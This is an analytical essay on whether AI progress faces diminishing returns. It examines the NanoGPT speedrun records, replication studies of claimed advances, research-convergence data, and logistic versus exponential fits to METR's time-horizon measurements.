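The NanoGPT speedrun is a better place to look for diminishing returns because it is scored by time and has no maximum score. Contestants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as quickly as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point is Andrej Karpathy's 2024 replication of the smallest GPT-2 model, which took 45 minutes.

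The first two rows below come from the dated log of records that the contest's founder, Jordan (2024), keeps in *Modded-NanoGPT*. The third row uses the time METR (2026) gives for the 77th record. The last row uses a social-media post in which Wang (2026) reports that an AI research project by Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, or 1.29 minutes. The gains per record and per month are compound averages.

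| Period | Time in minutes | New records | Total gain | Gain per record | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to November 2024 | 45 to 5.03 | 11 | 8.9-fold | 22% | 46% |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | 5.03 to 2.93 | 9 | 1.7-fold | 6% | 27% |
| February 2025 to March 2026 | 3.00 to 1.43 | 56 | 2.1-fold | 1.3% | 5–6% |
| March to June 2026 | 1.43 to 1.29 | | 1.1-fold | | 3–4% |

The third row starts at a slightly slower time because Jordan changed the timing rules, which added about four seconds to the same code.

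Training became 35 times faster in two years, but most of that gain came in the first eight months. If the average pace of those months had continued, a run would have taken about two seconds by March 2026 instead of 86. Meanwhile, the rate of new records rose from about 2.5 a month to about four. This is the pattern of Zeno's breakthrough, in which discoveries become more frequent but each adds less progress.

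To see which curve fits, we can take three simple rules that each reproduce the total gain of the first 20 improvements and extrapolate them to the 77th record.

| Rule | Predicted time |
|---|---|
| All improvements are equally large | 0.09 seconds |
| The nth improvement is proportional to 1/n | 66 seconds |
| Each improvement is 11% smaller than the last | 135 seconds |
| Actual record | 86 seconds |

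The 1/n rule comes closest, though progress in the real contest slowed slightly more. Erdil and Sevilla found nearly the same rule in video-game speedruns. The third rule implies that no run could take less than about 2.2 minutes, a limit contestants have since beaten easily.

The choice of scale matters here as well. The January 2025 code could complete 20 runs an hour, the March 2026 code 42, and the June code about 47. The number of runs per hour rose by an average of 2.3 a month in the first eight months and about 1.6 a month afterwards, which is much closer to a straight line.

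Progress also paused for several months, which the averages don't show. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by about 20% in three months, to 2 minutes 20 seconds. One reader of *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* said they had thought the contest was saturated after its 15-fold gain. Many small changes ended the pause, rather than one big idea. The post lists 16, each estimated to save between half a second and four seconds. About a third of the savings came from better engineering, such as faster code for the chips, and the rest from changes to the model and its training.

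### Where the speedrun's gains came from

METR used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to help sort the 77 records by where their main idea came from. Contestants took some ideas directly from papers or software libraries, adapted others, and invented the rest.

| Origin of the idea | Share of the 31-fold gain |
|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted | 3.0-fold |
| Invented | 1.6-fold |

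Only one of the first 20 records introduced an invention, the optimizer Muon. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. A third of the later records introduced inventions. Contestants seem to have started with a backlog of published methods and relied more on their own ideas as it ran down. This fits the explanation that researchers first use the ideas that bring the most gain for the least work.

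The size of a gain had little to do with how original the idea was. Muon made training 1.26 times faster when contestants introduced it, but a better learning rate and a published way of encoding word positions had already made training 1.43 times faster. METR found that shallow and moderate contributions accounted for about 21-fold of the total speedup, leaving roughly 1.5-fold for the deeper ones. Contestants kept introducing deep ideas until the end, including a new attention mechanism in the 58th record, but these ideas brought small gains.

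The log doesn't show whether a change gained little because the idea was small or because it overlapped with earlier changes. It records the gain from each change when it was added, with dozens of others already in place. A method that saved 1% in 2026 might have saved 10% in 2024. Testing this would require adding the late changes to the original code one at a time.

Extra search effort brings less progress than it used to, at least when AI agents do the searching. Prime Intellect ran agents on the contest's optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of minutes. About 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods, but they needed fresh human records to keep improving. They also struggled to think of new methods, so a better searcher might have found more.

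Some late gains came from fixing bugs rather than from discoveries. METR describes an AI agent that found a setting the compiled code had silently ignored for months. Such a fix makes training faster but gives little evidence about how many ideas are left.

### A small target that never moves

The contest makes early progress look faster than it was, because it began with an old design and contestants spent the first months adopting discoveries that others had made over five years. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind Gundlach and colleagues' study, treats the speedrun as a repeat of the progress made since GPT-2 in 2019. Spread over those seven years, the gain is about 1.6-fold a year, compared with nearly sevenfold a year by the contest's own dates.

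A fixed target also keeps tests from getting more expensive. In the speedrun, every record makes the next test cheaper, and a run now costs about a thirty-fifth of what it originally did. Smaller gains take more runs to confirm, though, because the rules require enough runs to show with 99% confidence that the average loss meets the target. At the frontier, models get larger and each realistic test costs more, so returns could diminish faster there than in the speedrun, even if the supply of ideas were the same.

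Designs in the contest also converge, because contestants normally start from the current record and modify it. A very different design that begins slower will not appear in the log. Jordan links to a version built on RWKV, an alternative to the transformer, but no record uses it. The rules also exclude some ideas. In January 2025, someone changed how the program splits text into pieces and reached the target in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99. The run didn't count because contestants must leave the stream of text unchanged.

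Eventually, fixed overheads will matter more than discoveries. The dark-energy post notes that loading data and preparing the chips take up a growing share of such short runs, and suggests counting operations instead of seconds. It predicts that the contest will reach a limit at some point, but that efficiency could first improve by several more orders of magnitude, especially if contestants could make larger changes to the design.

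It is uncertain how many of the gains carry over to larger models. Jordan agrees that some of the tricks probably won't scale. In October 2024, he enlarged the then-current version to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2 of that size on a test of everyday reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That made the large model 2.5 times cheaper to train, while the small model was by then training 3.75 times faster. The two figures measure slightly different things, but most of the gain seems to have carried over. Willison quotes Karpathy as saying that many of the improvements behind his later $73 replication came from the speedrun.

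The dark-energy post finds nothing in the speedrun that, like the transformer, clearly becomes more valuable with scale. It suggests that some tricks, such as a particular learning rate, work only at one size. If the most valuable discoveries are the ones that gain from scale, a contest on a small model will miss them, and its slowdown is weak evidence of how many remain.

### Claimed advances under a second test

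Outside contests that time every new method on the same hardware, researchers report gains over baselines they choose themselves, and later studies often find smaller gains.

The best-known early example is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), by Narang and colleagues at Google. They tested many of the changes to the transformer that researchers had proposed since 2017, all in one shared setting. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did were mostly either minor changes or ones developed in the same codebase that the study used. Narang and colleagues suspected that many gains depend on implementation details.

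Anyone who counted the published modifications as discoveries would therefore have overestimated the discovery rate in those years. But the study doesn't show that returns were diminishing. If the same share of claims failed every year, the count would be too high throughout, but its trend would still be correct.

Earlier studies had claimed that rival optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) compared ten optimizers, including AdamW, on four model sizes and tuned each one carefully. Many of the claimed gains shrank, partly because earlier comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW. The best optimizers, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

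If Muon's advantage keeps falling by the same amount with each doubling in size, it will disappear before models reach 3 billion parameters. The transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grew with scale. However, METR lists Muon as a discovery that could carry over to large models, and notes that the developers of the frontier-scale models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. Their adoption is some evidence that Muon still helps at that size, but it doesn't measure the benefit. Wen and colleagues measured the decline over only a twelvefold range of model sizes, so it may well level off in larger models.

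Returns also diminish because some discoveries lose value with scale. As developers move to larger models, they find fewer new improvements and lose part of what they gained from earlier ones. So far, the growth in the transformer's value with scale has been much larger than these losses.

### Seven million papers

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that convergence itself uses up ideas. In search models such as Kortum's, the supply of ideas depends on what researchers have already found, and the only thing that matters about the researchers is how many there are. Lu and colleagues argue that how widely they search also matters. If a breakthrough draws nearly everyone to one approach, the field may lose the variety that would have led to the next breakthrough.

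One study analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, taken from the open catalogue OpenAlex. For each year, it identified the most distinctive keywords in every abstract and measured how unevenly researchers used them. The measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if all keywords are equally common and close to 1 if a few dominate. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and reached 0.33 within eight years. AlexNet had caused no such change in 2012. AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to more than 55% over the same eight years.

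Researchers also moved into AI. Lu and colleagues sorted 3.7 million authors into AI, systems or theory and found 918,862 switches between these fields, 54% of which ended in AI. Up to half of all switches would have ended there even if as many people had left AI as entered it, so the 54% share alone does not show a large shift. Switches into AI outnumbered switches out by at least 70,000.

They describe the typical newcomer as mid-career, with the probability of a move peaking at age 31.8. But their supplement defines age as years since a researcher's first paper. If that definition is taken literally, the peak falls among people who are probably in their fifties.

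Peer review seems to have suffered as well. In 73,089 reviews from 2017 to 2025, reviewers' confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. Confidence also fell outside AI, and Lu and colleagues suspect that conferences were struggling to match papers with experts.

To track ideas, they treat every noun in a title or abstract as one idea. A noun is stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it in that year and at least ten in the next. It is new when it first becomes stable, and dead after three years without being stable, though it can return. The active stock is all nouns that have ever been stable, minus the dead ones. Lu and colleagues fitted the stock in each period with a logistic curve:

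L(t) = n₀ + K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here n₀ is the stock inherited from the previous period, n₀ + K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate, and t₀ is the year of fastest growth. After a saturation year, the model multiplies the curve by an exponentially decaying factor, so the stock can fall below its ceiling.

The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then declined each time. Each breakthrough also raised the ceiling, but the stock later fell below it, slightly after AlexNet and much further after the transformer. Since large language models spread widely in 2022, the stock has begun to bend downward before reaching a new ceiling. Lu and colleagues conclude that stronger breakthroughs exhaust their ideas sooner, though they say the period after 2022 is too short for a definite claim.

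They found a similar cycle in structural biology, where a new form of electron microscopy and then the protein-structure program AlphaFold each brought a wave of new terms. New microscopy terms were already declining before *Nature Methods* named the technique its method of the year for 2015. AlphaFold introduced fewer new terms but revived many old ones, because it solved structures that researchers had given up on. A breakthrough can therefore add to the supply of research ideas as well as use it up.

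Lu and colleagues also simulated a policy that might worsen convergence. Several AI conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. In the simulation, 5 of 100 scientists submit about 20 papers per round and the others about two. Before the model matches papers to reviewers by topic, those five have 5% of the reviewing weight without the policy and about 34% under its strongest version. Under that version, accepted papers cluster around the five scientists' tastes. The result depends on chosen settings, in which a reviewer's taste counts 7.5 times as much as a paper's quality. Lu and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a forecast.

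### Do nouns measure ideas?

A new noun is a poor sign of a new idea in machine learning, because researchers often name techniques with existing words, such as "attention", "agent" and "prompt". A new product name also counts as an idea once ten papers a year mention it. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with phrases of several words, which should include some of the reused terms. But neither nouns nor phrases indicate importance, so the transformer still counts the same as a forgotten dataset.

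The fixed threshold of ten papers makes the stock grow with the size of the field. A noun that appears in one of every 20,000 abstracts is in 5 papers when the field publishes 100,000 a year, and in 20 when it publishes 400,000. It would become a "new idea" even though its share of abstracts had not changed. The rising ceilings may therefore partly reflect the growing number of papers. A shrinking stock is harder to explain this way, since growth in the field should push it up.

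The fitted curves are less informative than they look. The methods section describes separate fits for the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. Each curve has six parameters, and the middle period, from AlexNet to the transformer, has only about six yearly values, so the curve can match them almost regardless of the underlying pattern. No separate curve was fitted for language models, so the evidence for a ceiling specific to them is weaker still.

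The last few years have a more serious problem. A noun counts as stable in a given year only if at least ten papers use it the following year. The data end in December 2025, so no noun can be stable in 2025. Nouns from 2024 need ten papers from 2025, which the catalogue had probably not finished indexing. Fewer nouns would then count as new and more would count as dead, so the curve for the stock would bend downward even if researchers were introducing terms as quickly as before. Unless the series stops a year or two earlier, the decline after 2022 could come entirely from the cut-off. The same doubt applies to the severe fall after the transformer if most of it occurred in those years.

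Even a real decline in new terms need not mean less progress, because a field can lose vocabulary when one method replaces many. Before the transformer, researchers in translation, summarisation and question answering used different designs, each with its own terms. The transformer was an advance because it could handle all three tasks, and it made many of those terms obsolete. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising faster around 2024, while the vocabulary was supposedly shrinking. Some new ideas may be missing from the papers, since leading laboratories publish less of their work than universities do.

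Lu and colleagues could accept all this, because their main claim is about what will succeed the current paradigm. A field can advance quickly along one path while losing the people and ideas that would have opened another. Their evidence for convergence since 2017 doesn't depend on the noun stock and is fairly strong, but it covers computer science as a whole. A researcher who moves from databases to AI makes computer science less diverse but may bring new methods into AI. By Lu and colleagues' measure, AI has gained more new terms and lost fewer than the rest of computer science.

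The best test of Lu and colleagues' claim would be whether convergence delays the next breakthrough. AlexNet and the transformer came five years apart, and the wave of language models began about five years after that. The wait has not lengthened so far, but language models built directly on the transformer, so they needed little of the variety that Lu and colleagues think the field is losing.

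## What a series of paradigms adds up to, and whether the curve can be read in advance

If every paradigm levels off, long-run progress depends on how often new ones arrive and how much each one adds. Suppose five paradigms start ten years apart, and each follows a logistic curve that rises from 8% to 92% of its total gain within its own decade. The table compares three cases. In the first, every paradigm adds 100 units. In the second, the gains double each time, from 100 to 1,600, and in the third, they halve each time, from 100 to about 6.

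| Year | Equal gains | Doubling gains | Halving gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 108 | 96 |
| 20 | 200 | 316 | 148 |
| 30 | 300 | 731 | 174 |
| 40 | 400 | 1,560 | 187 |
| 50 | 492 | 2,978 | 193 |
| 60 | 500 | 3,099 | 194 |

Until year 40, equal gains produce a straight line. Gains that double each decade produce roughly exponential growth. With halving gains, the total flattens out and would never exceed 200, even if the series were endless. If the nth paradigm added 100/n units, the total would grow logarithmically, without a limit. The linear, exponential and logarithmic models can therefore describe a series of paradigms as well as a series of discoveries. Chollet's view that paradigm shifts also come from a finite pool is closest to the last column.

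The total gain from a series of paradigms depends as much on when they arrive as on how much each one adds. If each adds the same amount but each wait is twice as long as the last, the total grows with the logarithm of time.

Even when equal gains from each paradigm add up to a straight line, progress slows periodically. The field advances by about 13 units a year in the middle of each paradigm and by 7 when one gives way to the next. A slowdown of nearly half is therefore normal in a field that will keep advancing, and the total gives little early warning that a series is about to end. In year 48, the pace is 7.5 units a year if the fifth paradigm is the last and 9 if a sixth is on its way. The two cases don't differ clearly until around year 50, when the pace is 3.5 units a year without a sixth paradigm and 7 with one.

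### Why airspeed records stopped

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, gives the airspeed record as an example of a series that ended. By his account, the record passed through three or four generations of engine, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each type until it neared its physical limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last type, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. The record has stood since because nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop anything faster.

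A forecaster who knew only the earlier records would have expected another generation. Alexander thinks that an engineer could have calculated the ramjet's limit and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for its successor. They would have needed to know about engines and budgets as well as the curve. Similarly, epidemiologists can predict when an epidemic will slow if they know how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it.

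Alexander mainly argues that people tend to announce the slowdown too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted the same for growth in solar power, but both trends continued. He chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts succeed.

### Why early data say little about the ceiling

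In the logistic equation, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If growth started at rate g and has fallen to rate r, the ceiling is N/(1 − r/g), where N is the current level.

| Current growth rate as a share of the initial rate | Ceiling as a multiple of the current level |
|---|---|
| 99% | 100 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 40% | 1.7 |

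Suppose a forecaster measures the current growth rate at 95% of the initial rate, with a margin of error of five percentage points. The ceiling could then be as low as ten times the current level, or there could be no ceiling. After the curve bends, the same margin matters little. A measurement of 40%, for example, puts the ceiling between 1.5 and 1.8 times the current level.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons. The left side of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. METR also says it had seen no sign of the growth slowing down.

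### One logistic curve, or two multiplied together

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that the same data support a plateau equally well. They fitted a logistic curve to data from 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, so by their estimate growth had already peaked.

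They also proposed a model in which a language model's horizon is its base ability multiplied by a factor for reasoning, with each component following its own logistic curve. In this fit, base ability reaches its inflection point in November 2024, soon after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning reaches its own in June 2026. Progress then levels off unless another breakthrough of similar size follows.

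The researchers compared the curves by their mean squared error, the average squared distance between the predicted and measured horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

These errors are a poor guide to the shape of the trend because they are measured in minutes, so the longest horizons dominate. An error of 10% on a horizon of 200 minutes adds 400 to the sum of squared errors, while an error of 100% on a horizon of 4 minutes adds 16. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors.

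The model with two exponentials in the last row could match METR's curve almost exactly, because it becomes a single exponential when the reasoning factor is close to 1. Its error is still eight times larger because the researchers fitted it to success on individual tasks, not to the horizons. The errors therefore partly reflect what each curve was fitted to. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and present their model as an alternative, not a firm forecast.

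Their paper also includes a theorem about several logistic curves multiplied together. Each curve contributes its full growth rate before it bends and almost nothing afterwards. With three curves, the product first grows at three times the rate of a single curve, then at twice the rate, then at the same rate, and then stops. Its growth rate only ever falls, though the result can look like one long exponential. In the model they fitted to the data, growth can also speed up, because the model includes a reasoning factor that starts near 1 and becomes important later.

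### Did the next model overshoot?

Alexander replied in May that the next model released after the analysis was far above the logistic curve. METR's figures mostly support him. A logistic curve bends at half its ceiling. The bend in June 2025 falls between the releases of o3 in April and GPT-5 in August, which had horizons of about 1.8 and 2.3 hours, so the ceiling was probably between three and five hours. METR then changed its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon to about three hours and would raise the ceiling to roughly four to seven hours.

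In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and half that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. That puts GPT-5.2 within the possible range of the ceiling and Opus 4.6 well above it. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so this measurement alone doesn't settle whether the model exceeded the ceiling. Lee adds that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

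In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos exceeded the logistic curve, but the unreliable measurements make it hard to say by how much.

The newest models exceeded METR's original exponential too, so the overshoot doesn't support that curve either. If GPT-5's three-hour horizon had doubled every seven months, the best horizon in February would have been about 5.4 hours, less than half of Opus 4.6's. The spring results also don't test the two-component model, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. By then, the existing tasks were too short to measure the best models.

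### Equal multiples, unequal steps

The horizon may not be the right quantity to extrapolate. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relationship without that assumption, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely changed across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily with task length outside that range. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

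If ability rose at a constant rate, the horizon would grow much faster in the flat region and then return to its usual pace. A forecaster could mistake this for a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns.

On all 12 of their measures, Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's method did, mostly because its predictions improved for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. They also calculated an ability score for each system, independent of minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, so METR's chart may be more accurate as a chart of ability than of task length. On that reading, the straight line means that ability has risen steadily, and the exponential comes from expressing ability in minutes.

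The longest tasks in their data take about 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for longer ones. In November, METR extended its tests with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially five months after Ge and colleagues expected the curve for reasoning to bend. That counts against an early plateau, but the exact pace is less certain because the human completion times for the added long tasks are estimates.

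The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR's staff asked them to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How reliability changes the curve

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that reliability is the main weakness of current systems. He thinks much of the recent gain came from tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from larger models. If so, the horizon has at least one component that Ge and colleagues did not include.

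Data on OpenAI's research tasks suggest that the required success rate does affect the trend. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount with each doubling of task length, as METR's method assumes, these four percentages imply the following horizons.

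| Required success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The calculation is rough, especially in the second row, which extrapolates to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But the October value agrees with Naam, who puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes after his own adjustments and Google's at about nine. He estimates that extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

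A constant gap of that size wouldn't change the shape of the trend. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 20 months. A widening gap would matter more, because reliable performance on real work would grow more slowly than the benchmark, and might level off while the benchmark kept rising. The OpenAI figures suggest a widening gap at 80% success, but much less strongly at 50%.

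### Lindy's law

For someone who doesn't trust any model of AI progress, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019 and so expects it to last "on average, another seven years". He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

The 22% figure is based on the assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. If the seven years so far are a fraction u of that life, the whole life is 7/u years. The trend ends within two years if 7/u is less than 9, which means u is above 7/9. Since every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance is 2/9, or 22%.

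This is the same as assuming that the trend's total lifetime follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. The median remaining life is then seven years, but the average is infinite, so "on average" is wrong. The trend has a 1% chance of lasting over 700 years in total and a 0.1% chance of lasting over 7,000, and these rare long lifetimes raise the average without limit. A different exponent can make the average seven years, but it also changes the chance that Alexander reports.

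| Pareto exponent | Chance of ending within 2 years | Median remaining life | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 21 years | infinite |
| 1 | 22% | 7 years | infinite |
| 1.5 | 31% | 4.1 years | 14 years |
| 2 | 40% | 2.9 years | 7 years |

Nothing shows that technological trends follow any of these distributions, and Alexander says he doesn't know what a Pareto assumption means for AI. If a trend depends on breakthroughs that arrive as a Poisson process, we may learn nothing from its age about how long it will continue. If it depends on spending that grows faster than the economy, the longer it has lasted, the less time it has left. Testing the law would require a large collection of past trends, chosen without regard to how long they lasted.

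The estimate also depends on the start date. If the trend began with AlexNet in 2012, the chance that it ends within two years falls to 13%. But Alexander defines the law by the time since a trend last changed shape, and both the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index seem to have sped up around 2024. If we count from then, the chance of another change within two years is about 50%, though that change could be another acceleration.

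Observers don't look at random moments either. Once a trend has attracted attention or begun to show strain, they are more likely to ask whether it will end. Still, Alexander offers the law only as a default for people who reject more detailed models. It does counter excessive confidence, since someone who is sure growth will stop next year needs a reason beyond the fact that all growth eventually stops.

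### Would AGI need a new paradigm?

Some researchers expect language models to level off before they reach AGI. Yann LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. One common argument is that language models lack continual learning. A deployed model's parameters are normally fixed, so it can take notes but can't turn months of experience into lasting skills as a person does. If that ability requires a different design from the start, more training of the current kind won't produce it.

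The opposing argument is that language models no longer learn only by imitating text, since reinforcement learning also rewards them for solving problems. Developers can retrain them every few months, and may not have worked hard on continual learning because they haven't yet needed it. A system also doesn't have to match people at everything to take over much of AI research, and it could help find the design that replaces it while remaining poor at learning on the job.

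In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that AGI could arrive soon even if the sceptics are right. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so by Lindy's law the median wait for an equally important idea is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an idea as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is sixteen years, with a 25% chance within five.

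The 25% estimates don't depend much on Lindy's law. If ideas like the transformer arrived as a Poisson process, once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years would be 28%. For ideas like deep learning, with an average wait of sixteen years, the chance of one within five years would be 27%. The number of new ideas AGI requires matters more. At one idea every nine years, there is a 43% chance of at least one within five years but only an 11% chance of at least two. Even if an idea as important as the transformer arrives, it might not be the one that language models lack.

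Alexander expects the wait to be shorter than Lindy's law implies because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly. He says growth in research usually offsets the increasing difficulty of new ideas and keeps the time between advances roughly constant. But the gaps in his own list of landmarks shrink from 43 years, between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning, to seven, five and then two years. Progress may be accelerating, or he may be including smaller advances in recent years, as in Zeno's breakthrough.

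### Would progress resume where it stopped?

It takes time to show that a new idea is valuable. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, but Alexander attributes most of that delay to building up compute, which laboratories now have. He expects them to keep scaling language models while that works. If it stops working, he thinks they will spend a few months trying existing alternatives, and then "scaling will continue from wherever it left off".

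Reasoning models support his view, because they kept progress going while OpenAI's pretraining barely improved. But they added to language models rather than replacing them, so laboratories could keep their existing models and most of their methods. The convergence that Lu and colleagues describe could also leave fewer well-developed alternatives to try. The airspeed record shows that a possible successor doesn't help if nobody pays to develop it, though companies have a much stronger motive to pay for better AI than governments had to pay for faster aircraft.

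A new approach might also start slowly and then rise much faster than the old trend. Researchers may already have spent a decade on it without impressive results, so outsiders would barely have noticed it. If it learns more like a brain and hardly relies on imitating people, it could stay almost useless until shortly before it surpasses them. Combining it with language models would probably smooth the transition, because it could start with the knowledge those models already have. In either case, there is no particular reason to expect the new curve to have the same slope as the old one.

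Developers could run short of new text for pretraining around 2030, after which simply scaling up would become much slower. If language models still haven't automated most AI research by the early 2030s, the case that AGI needs a new paradigm will be considerably stronger.

### Faster-than-exponential fits

Some forecasters expect the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially instead. In a simple version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The table compares the horizon's growth under this model with a steady doubling every four months.

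| Months | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| 24 | 64-fold | 415-fold |
| 36 | 512-fold | 3.8 million-fold |
| 40 | 1,024-fold | infinite |

After a year, the exponential and the faster curve differ by about 30%, while the upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower end. The data can therefore barely distinguish the two curves, and even people who favour the faster one rely mainly on conceptual arguments. Forecasts that are almost identical for the next model can still be very different for 2030.

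One of these arguments is that a system better than people at everything should be able to finish a project of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. If such a system will ever exist, the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential. Kokotajlo reaches the same conclusion by arguing that very long tasks require few additional skills. AI systems that speed up AI research could also bend the curve upwards.

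However, METR defines the horizon by a fixed success rate, not by comparison with people. A system with a 0.1% chance of ruining its work in any given hour would have a 50% horizon of 693 hours, even if no human could do better. To reach an infinite horizon, it would have to stop making fatal errors or always recover from them.

Tasks may also keep getting harder as they get longer, because longer tasks are more likely to contain a very hard step. Suppose the difficulty of each of a task's n steps is drawn at random, and a model succeeds if the best of its m draws from the same distribution exceeds the hardest step. Each of the m + n draws is equally likely to be the largest, so the model succeeds with probability m/(m + n), and its 50% horizon is m steps. This reproduces the gradual fall in success that METR observes as tasks get longer. The horizon therefore grows exponentially if m does,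 and faster only if m grows faster.

The historical evidence is mixed. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the hyperbolic, which accelerates towards infinity. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that growth in time horizons has since increased, from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. But the post attributes the increase to reinforcement learning and expects it to be temporary. A few years of data can fit either a single increase in slope or continuous acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

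The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project. According to Naam, it predicted that AI systems would by now complete software tasks that take people months. He also cites Benjamin Todd's estimate, extrapolated from Anthropic's own capability index, that they can now do tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours, or about one working week. Task length has therefore grown much more slowly than the scenario predicted. But AI research may have sped up sooner than predicted. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic came several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.
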